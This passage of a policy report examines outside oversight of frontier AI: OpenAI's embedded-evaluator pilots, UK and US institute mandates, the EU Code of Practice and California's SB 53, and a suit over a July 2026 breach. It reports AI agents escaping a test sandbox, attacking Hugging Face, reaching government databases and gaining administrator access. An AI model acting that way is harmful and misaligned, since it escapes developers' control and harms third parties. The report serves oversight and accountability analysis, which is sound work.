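The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because an unreleased model was involved in the July breach, and customers and outside researchers can't test such models themselves. Developers can protect secrets without a complete ban. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR wrote a private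 report for each company, and the public report included non-public information only with the companies' approval.

When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to a contact at the company. Transluce can then take it to OpenAI's executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. This is probably the strongest part of the agreement, because it brings an outsider's evidence to the board, which can overrule management. But Transluce's published terms do not require the committee to answer a complaint, give reasons or tell the public what it decided.

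### What a refused request reveals

Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

Suppose Transluce asks for transcripts in which hundreds of agents worked together, and OpenAI refuses. The public would learn from the disclosure roughly what OpenAI won't let Transluce examine, and readers could then discount any general conclusion about OpenAI's agents. But Transluce still wouldn't have the transcripts, so the scope of its review wouldn't change.

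A published refusal could still help change the scope later. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, and the refusal would be an obvious starting point for negotiating the details, which aren't yet settled. Journalists, customers or legislators could also ask OpenAI to explain the refusal. All of this depends on somebody applying pressure after the first report is published.

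This already improves on what OpenAI allowed in the summer. Between 21 July and 11 August, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, says OpenAI received a 61-page document while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers of the summary could not tell whether anything had been redacted.

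A list of refused requests includes only what the assessors thought to ask for. If they don't know a dataset exists, they won't request it, and neither they nor their readers will know it is missing. Talking to employees is one of the best ways to find out what to ask for, so tight rules on interviews also make the list less informative.

Assessors may hold back as well. Transluce hopes to return in 2027, and an organisation that depends on a company's invitation has some reason not to fill its report with complaints. A short list of refusals could mean that OpenAI was generous or that Transluce was cautious. Readers can learn more from whether OpenAI refused something the assessor needed to answer its main question than from the number of refusals.

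### "Employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators with access like that of its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The November agreements fall short of these pledges. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She compared this to being an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Her stronger argument was about scope. She said interviews "help you find your blind spots", and an evaluator who talks only to people chosen by the company may share its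 blind spots.

Time limits access too. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the July breach spent six days on site in total and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Transluce is better placed because it has six weeks and makes software for analysing agents' behaviour. But access to many transcripts doesn't mean a person will read them.

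In October METR had described what it would want for a full assessment of a developer's alignment. The goal was to establish the worst plausible outcomes from the developer's AI agents. Mother Jones reports that evaluators would ideally be able to use the same code and systems as an employee "studying similar questions", including the company's training code and simulators. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's agreed work would be "less expansive" than this.

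METR's wording is more useful than Altman's because employees of a large AI company don't all have the same access. A salesperson's access would be useless to an evaluator, and few people in any company can see everything. METR's standard compares an assessor's access with that of the employees who work on the question under study. An assessor studying monitoring should be able to see what OpenAI's monitoring researchers see, and both sides can check whether that is true.

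OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can use a set process to get statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

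The lack of an agreed standard is a fair reason to start with pilots, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI started with less than its chief executive had promised, or less than METR had proposed a month earlier. Security is a better explanation. Reuters reports that AI companies fear evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. That fear would justify the escorts and company-owned devices that OpenAI used in the summer. It is a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose the interviewees, since OpenAI can screen the assessors beforehand, as it does at Transluce.

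GovAI recommends that embedded assessments cover at least three areas: how developers monitor their internal agents, what permissions and security controls those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots cover alignment and, if METR's second assessment goes ahead, monitoring. None of the four pilots focuses mainly on permissions and security controls. GovAI also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter, but Apollo's and Transluce's pilots both have an end date, after which OpenAI can choose whether to invite the two organizations back.

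OpenAI could meet Altman's pledge later, and the plan for a broader Transluce assessment suggests that it may. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, partly because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, and thinks all four assessors are good choices. But he notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for a weaker commitment, the White House Accord, and did not mention the September pledge.

### The Accord, AEF-1 and Anthropic's evaluators

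Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the Accord in late September. Among other voluntary steps, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to the text quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An auditor usually checks whether a company follows existing rules, while an evaluator may look for dangers that the rules leave out. Because the pledge allows either, a company can choose an auditor and with it the narrower scope. The quoted pledge also doesn't specify how much the outsider can see, who pays or what the public learns. All of OpenAI's pilots except perhaps Goodfire's could satisfy it, and so could much weaker arrangements.

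Evaluators have begun to set their own terms. Apollo considers "meta-transparency" essential, meaning that it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo, or ask for redactions, simply because a finding was unfavourable. That promise is valuable but will be hard for outsiders to check, because almost any embarrassing document inside an AI company also contains something confidential.

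Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. This commits Transluce to documenting its conditions in its final report, but not to claiming they are adequate. If all four assessors used the standard, readers could compare their agreements directly, and it would be harder for OpenAI to give one assessor much worse terms than another without anyone noticing. AEF-1 also slightly weakens OpenAI's reply to its critics, because OpenAI could have started from this shared minimum, even though it may not settle every question about embedded work.

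Anthropic has promised wider access but began with a less independent evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide in early October, reports that Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. The first evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

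A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet this standard, because it has a partnership with OpenAI worth far more than the evaluation. Its staff may do careful work, but a harsh report could damage that partnership. Transluce avoids this problem by taking no money from OpenAI, although it still depends on OpenAI for access.

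Anthropic acknowledged, as OpenAI did in November, that nobody had settled the standards for access, reporting and funding. In early October, Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. If those nonprofits received the employee-like access Anthropic has promised, they would be more independent than Accenture and could see more than OpenAI has agreed to show Transluce.

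## The UK and US AI institutes: scope set by ministers

Some governments test AI models themselves. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States had one by mid-2024. Ministers can change what these institutes study without passing a law, and both governments did so in 2025, within four months of each other.

### The British institute's first list of risks

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for early evaluations: abilities that criminals or attackers could misuse, impacts on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. Societal impacts included psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, trust in institutions, biased outputs and discrimination. The department expected the list to grow as the institute did.

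The government presented this plan to Parliament as a command paper, which does not need a vote. Under the plan, the institute would not be a regulator or be responsible for decisions to release models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute still depends on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share their models. In July 2025, an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister's reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), restated general policy and made no commitment.

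### Crime in, bias out

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's press release that day, states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also announces a criminal misuse team that will work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

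The 2023 priorities had included bias but not freedom of speech, so only the exclusion of bias dropped work the government had announced. Yet Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Those remarks are consistent with excluding bias only if the institute had done little work on it, even though bias was in its founding plan.

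Kyle informed Parliament on 24 February, ten days after the speech, in a written statement that the Lords received as *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that day, Kyle (2025) said his department was handling bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He wrote that the change matched "public expectations" of the institute, but cited no evidence. He had also "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing both open and closed models. This instruction changed less than it might suggest, because the 2023 plan had already put open-source systems in scope, but it clearly shows that the minister directs the institute.

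The table compares the 2023 plan and the 2025 press release with later work, mostly from posts on the AI Security Institute's website.

| Subject | 2023 plan | February 2025 press release | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Priority | Priority | Report on models' hacking ability, May 2026 |
| Loss of control | Priority | Not mentioned | Report on whether AI will become harder to oversee, May 2026 |
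| Privacy | Priority | Not mentioned | International tests of whether AI agents leak sensitive information, July 2025 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Priority | Not mentioned | Study of AI against debaters and canvassers, June 2026 |
| Bias and discrimination | Priority | Excluded | Left to other parts of the department |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Added | New criminal misuse team |

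The persuasion row is the most useful for judging whether the announcement changed the research. Persuasion was listed as a societal risk in 2023 and was absent from the 2025 press release, yet the institute's researchers later helped produce one of the largest studies of it. Work on loss of control also continued, and Kyle's letter, unlike the press release, mentioned dangers from "the models themselves".

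Official descriptions of the institute's work became narrower. In October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament, a minister told the Lords that the institute studied cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. The list did not include societal impacts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute's first public summary of its results, describes all its testing since November 2023 as covering areas "critical to national security and public safety". That description fits the 2025 announcement better than the original plan.

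The renaming therefore seems to have changed how the government described the work more than the work itself, with bias as the likely exception. Researchers can present persuasion as a security problem, since hostile states and fraudsters both use it. They would find that much harder with a model that gives women worse career advice, and anyone at the institute who wanted to study one would have had to explain why the minister's statement did not apply.

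### The American mandate

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presents the change as a reform made at President Trump's direction and cites no law or vote in Congress. CAISI stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

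Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had limited innovators in the name of national security. If he meant limits set by the institute, it is unclear which ones, because companies had agreed to its tests voluntarily. CAISI's agreements with developers are also voluntary. It leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, and it is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Concentrating on "demonstrable" risks could exclude a good deal, because evaluators often run a test to find out whether a risk is real. Loss of control, which was one of Britain's four priorities, was much harder to demonstrate in June 2025 than it is now.

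CAISI's other duties mix testing with trade policy. It compares American systems with those of adversaries, checks the adversaries' systems for backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior", and represents the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. It is also the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. CAISI may therefore find it awkward to publish a damning report on an American model that it is defending against foreign regulators.

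CAISI's duty to look for covert behaviour applies only to adversaries' systems, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later belonged to an American company. CAISI has no specific instruction to test American models for such behaviour, though it could, since the statement elsewhere mentions finding threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name, with support from lawmakers in both parties. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. Both may be right about different parts of the mandate, since the evaluation duties fit MacKenzie's view and the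 trade duties fit Carvao's.

An institute also needs money to carry out its mandate. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts the American agency's budget at $10 million a year and the British institute's at about £66 million. Even so, NIST's document on how to evaluate AI models, AI 800-2, is the main source for the international guidance described below.

### Who decides which models get tested

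British ministers can choose which risks their institute studies, but not which models. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had been given access.

Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* attributes this to Politico, whose sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official described it as the policy for every new frontier model. If the reporting is accurate, the US government can decide when the institute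 tests new models, and tests that start after a model's release cannot influence that release.

Access had at least partly returned by October. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name all the models, and he admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

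### International guidance on choosing tests

The two institutes also belong to an international network, which was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes did, but the Canadian, Australian and Singaporean institutes have kept the word.

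The network completed its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. It asks them to settle three things before running anything:

1. Why they are doing the evaluation, for example to compare models or to assess the risk of cyber misuse.
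2. What exactly they want to measure, including which aspects they are leaving out.
3. Whether the test really measures that, and how it relates to the real world.

Evaluators should survey the available benchmarks only after that. They should inspect the questions by hand where possible, and check for leaked answers and saturation. If a benchmark is only indirectly related to the danger, they should use threat models and expert knowledge to justify the connection. Evaluators who followed this advice would be unlikely to pick TruthfulQA just because their software already included it.

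The network also warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. Its own document has a similar limitation, because it excludes tests of AI agents and of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something. Evaluators would need those methods to investigate an escape from a sandbox, a flattering chatbot or a novice's attempt to make a pathogen. The network left them out because new evaluators will probably begin with automated tests, which is a sensible reason, and it plans to give agents particular attention next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

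None of this settles which risks a government should study. The closest guidance is a paper by the French institute, INESIA, on what to do when resources are short. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators should first establish what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. This is good advice for a small team with a client, but a public institute that followed it would always put last any risk that no minister had asked about, because work on that risk would inform no pending decision.

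### The case for ministers

Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, told The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies can't "mark their own homework" and that testing is a job for democratic institutions. The same argument favours having ministers, rather than the institute's own scientists, set its scope. Choosing whether to test for bias or bioweapons is partly a judgment about which harms matter most, and voters can remove a minister who gets it wrong.

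Ministers can also redirect a public body faster than a legislature could. Kyle's changes took effect on the day he announced them. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had the institute publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks, and set it to work on international standards before the next G20 meeting. His main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, which the 2025 press release had not mentioned.

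In practice, ministers are accountable only to the extent that Parliament finds out what they have done and can question them about it. On 7 September 2026, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the Commons about incidents with AI agents over the summer, including some reported by the institute. The same day, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to de Zoete that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

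### What a reorganisation can undo

Burnham had meanwhile abolished the institute's parent department. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published in July 2026, the institute moves to the Cabinet Office and the department's other work is divided between ministries. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argues that this is a mistake because the department had only just recovered from the upheaval of its creation, and the minister for AI now has responsibilities in two departments instead of the full support of one.

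The move weakened Kyle's reason for leaving bias out, which was that his department was dealing with it elsewhere. The institute's list of risks stayed the same. The fact sheet lists who is now responsible for the institute and for AI strategy, but not for the work on bias that Kyle had cited, though someone may well have taken it over. A subject that one minister moves out of an institute's scope can end up with no one responsible for it when another minister reorganises, even if nobody decided that it no longer matters. This can happen without a change of ruling party, since both changes happened under Labour governments.

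Parliamentary scrutiny also became more complicated. The Business and Trade Committee, since renamed, examines the business department, but the institute it wants to question now belongs to the Cabinet Office.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's objection

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) gives some support to both sides. The research group interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, evaluation firms, universities and civil society, and concluded that most evaluations seemed to serve "corporate needs or academic curiosity" more than the public or regulators. It wanted policymakers to say clearly what they needed to learn from evaluations, which Kyle roughly did. But it also found that the people AI affects had little part in designing tests, and suggested that governments require more public participation. Kyle's appeal to public expectations did not replace asking the public,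 and those most likely to suffer from biased systems had particular reason to want a say.

The group also argued that evaluations achieve little unless somebody can act on them, and that regulators would need powers to block unsafe releases. It repeated the point in July 2026. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the group praised the British institute's technical ability but called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release.

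MPs reached a similar view in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's protections, starting with the lack of a definition of unacceptable harm. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, the institute to supply the evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the limits. The public would be entitled to know who set each limit, on what evidence, and how to challenge it.

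This divides the work better than the present arrangement, because the people who measure a risk would not also have to negotiate with companies over what to do about it. It leaves open who decides what the institute investigates. If ministers alone decide, they will mostly receive evidence about risks they already had in mind. Parliament could require them to explain any change of scope to a committee before it takes effect, and could reserve a tenth of the institute's budget, about £6.6 million a year, for subjects its scientists choose. Ministers would still set the main priorities, but the institute could keep studying a risk after a minister lost interest in it.

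## The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53: risk lists backed by law

Britain's technology secretary changed his institute's priorities in a speech, but the European Union and California have tied their lists of AI risks to laws, which take longer to change. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the market. One way for these companies to meet the duties is through a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, defines in the statute itself which dangers count as catastrophic.

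### Four risks for every signatory

The Code's rules for the most advanced models are in one chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Independent experts, whom the Commission appointed as chairs, led nine months of drafting. Every company that signs this chapter must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or worse
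- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers"

Parts of this list go further than OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's High threshold for biology excludes accidents in legitimate laboratories, while the Code covers accidents as well as attacks. OpenAI had also dropped persuasion from its framework three months before the Code appeared, but as a signatory it still has to assess manipulation.

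The Code leaves most of the detail to the companies that sign it. Each company writes its own scenarios for how a risk could lead to harm. It then defines measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and decides what level is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not proceed with development or release. Two companies could therefore assess cyber offence using very different threat models, though each would have to justify its choices to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

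### How the compulsory list shrank

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, sorted systemic risks by type, nature and source, according to Digi-Con's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft*. The types included large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, the compulsory list had shrunk to four risks. The final text still includes automated AI development as a possible cause of loss of control. Discrimination became one of the risks that companies only had to consider.

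That month, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act joined others in objecting to the draft in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) says the draft would "fully reinterpret and narrow down a legal text that co-legislators agreed on". Its examples of neglected dangers include election manipulation, discrimination, restrictions on freedom of information, and models whose providers adopt extreme political positions.

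The critics had a point, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. But the same definition covers only risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a hiring tool can discriminate without being advanced. The drafters kept the list at four, but under the final Code signatories "will" also search for other systemic risks.

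### The search for a fifth risk

The search has three steps.

1. The company compiles a list of risks that its model might pose and that might be systemic. It has to draw on examples in an appendix, which include risks to public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power and intimate images made without consent. It must also take into account research, incidents and near misses, and anything relevant from the AI Office or the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act.
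2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. A systemic risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and it can spread at scale. Other characteristics, such as speed and irreversibility, count towards the assessment but are not essential.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.

As with the original four risks, the company must then develop scenarios for each risk it has identified, test for it, and decide whether it is acceptable. If measurable levels don't suit the new risk, the company can use other criteria. This makes it easier to add a risk than under OpenAI's five criteria, since a company can't exclude one merely because nobody has a good test for it or because society might recover.

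Emotional reliance on chatbots shows how a risk might still drop out. Public mental health is among the appendix's examples, and by late 2025 OpenAI had plenty of evidence about users in distress, so the risk should reach the first list. At the second step, OpenAI could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, since a weak model can also flatter a lonely person. The AI Office could reply that better memory and more convincing conversation make users more attached than older chatbots could. Both arguments are reasonable, but the company decides first whether the risk stays in.

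The company must describe its search for risks in a report to the AI Office, which receives it unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. It must also justify its conclusions about the risks it finds. But the Code does not explicitly require the company to list the risks it considered and rejected, with reasons. A company could therefore describe a sensible procedure without drawing attention to an inconvenient risk that the procedure excluded.

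So the search can force a company to consider a risk it would rather omit, but not to keep that risk on its list. For that, the AI Office has to notice the omission and challenge it. The chairs doubted that the Office had enough staff to do this. In a statement published with the Code, they called for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

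Outside researchers could help by publicising dangers, which makes them harder to leave off the first list next time. After a release, signatories must generally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These terms are better than those OpenAI gave Transluce, which cannot publish results on internal models, but the Code requires access only once a model is on the market.

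### Who can revise the European list

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, divides the power to revise among several bodies.

| Body | What it can do | Effect on the list of risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Encourage and facilitate a review of the Code (Article 56) | A revised Code could add or remove a compulsory risk |
| European Commission | Change the criteria for which models count as having systemic risk, by delegated act (Article 51) | None; it changes which models are covered |
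| Scientific panel | Alert the AI Office to a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU (Article 90) | Indirect; companies must take its information into account |
| European Parliament and Council | Amend the Act | Can change the definition of systemic risk or ban a practice outright |

The Act sets no interval for reviewing the Code. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office on reviews, and the chairs repeated in July that these should happen regularly, such as every two years. They would allow emergency updates only in "very rare and exceptional cases". With a two-year interval, the first review would be due in July 2027, and a risk that became obvious just after that review would normally not be considered until 2029.

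The AI Office can issue guidance in the meantime. In June 2026 it used the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) to ask experts how independent and how qualified outside evaluators should be. Such guidance affects who does the testing and how well, but it adds no risks to the list.

A delegated act is a rule that the Commission adopts under powers the legislature has given it. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has systemic risk. The chairs had written the chapter for 5 to 15 providers, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years, so they wanted the Commission to use its powers. Raising the threshold would spare less advanced models, and the companies still covered would have to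 assess the same four risks.

Only the legislature can change the definition of systemic risk. If the AI Office wanted to add emotional reliance to the compulsory list, it would have to show that the risk is specific to advanced models or ask for an amendment. In 2026 the legislature amended the Act to ban AI-generated intimate imagery. The Code already listed such images, when made without consent, as an example for companies to consider. A company could decide under the Code that the risk was not systemic, but the ban applies regardless.

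### California's definition of catastrophe

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services.

All of this depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

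- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Manipulation is not one of the three. An AI agent that tricked people out of their savings might qualify, because theft includes theft by false pretense, but a chatbot that changed the result of an election would not. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

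The statute also excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). Developers therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that another company's chatbot gives similar information. This baseline resembles Google DeepMind's more than OpenAI's.

The definition changed while the bill was before the legislature. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people and would have required audits from 2030. The final law halved the threshold but dropped the audit requirement, so developers need only describe how they use outside assessors.

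### A breach that kills nobody

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The Hugging Face breach fits them badly.

| Reportable incident | The July 2026 breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | No reported deaths or injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack without human oversight, but no reported harm near the thresholds |
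| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported deaths or injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The last row has an exception for tests designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception might not apply. But the state would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and breaking out of a sandbox that nobody is watching may involve no deception. On this reading, Mackenzie Arnold's view that the breach was seemingly not reportable looks right, though a lawyer could argue the opposite.

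Much worse breaches could also go unreported. Suppose an agent copied the medical records of ten million people and the clean-up cost $800 million. If nobody was physically hurt and the model had not deceived its developer, the incident would not meet any of the four descriptions. Ten separate attacks that each cost $200 million would not meet them either, despite a combined cost of $2 billion, because the damage must come from a single incident.

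European rules put less weight on casualties than California's do. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, says the Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California allows 15 days for most incidents. Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss can also require a company to reassess its whole framework, even if it involved a similar model from another company.

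A breach that developers don't have to report can still be relevant under SB 53, because the definition covers the risk of catastrophe, and an escape that does little damage may show that a catastrophic one is foreseeable. Large developers must manage the risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary of their assessments, normally every three months. But the developers write those assessments themselves, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

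### Annual advice to the legislature

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who SB 53 covers. The law doesn't require the department to review the definitions of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", so a recommendation could bring in more companies without adding any new risks to the law's scope.

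The department sends its report to the legislature, which has no duty to respond. A California Legislature analysis describes an earlier version of the bill that let the attorney general adjust its scope to keep up with the technology. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, told colleagues that the attorney general would no longer be able to issue regulations and that the department would recommend changes instead, according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

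There is a good argument for this change. An attorney general who can widen a law and then sue under it has a lot of power, and elected legislators should probably decide which companies have to comply. But the change makes revision slow. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took nearly nine months to become law. If a bill based on the first recommendations took as long, it would become law in autumn 2027 and normally take effect in January 2028.

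The legislature may also get too little evidence to see that the definition of catastrophe needs changing. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of critical safety incidents. Developers have to report only incidents that meet the current definition, so repeated serious breaches without injuries might never appear in the summary. Members of the public can also submit reports, but they will rarely know about an accident inside a company's test environment.

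### The suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over the July breach and other incidents. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two laws that are not specific to AI, the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provisions.

The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but had missed or ignored signs of escapes in the weeks before the attack. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements, but only those about catastrophic risk or a developer's compliance with its own framework, a limit the older law does not have.

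A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This claim does not require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a court can consider the danger as a whole, including incidents in which agents allegedly reached government databases and gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems.

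The Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of about 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though a court might count violations differently. A single violation of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order to change its testing would matter far more than either sum.

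OpenAI told CBS News that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). This is a reasonable objection about fairness, since Anthropic and Meta have reported similar accidents, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. No court had ruled on either claim when CBS News reported the suit.

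### New York and Illinois

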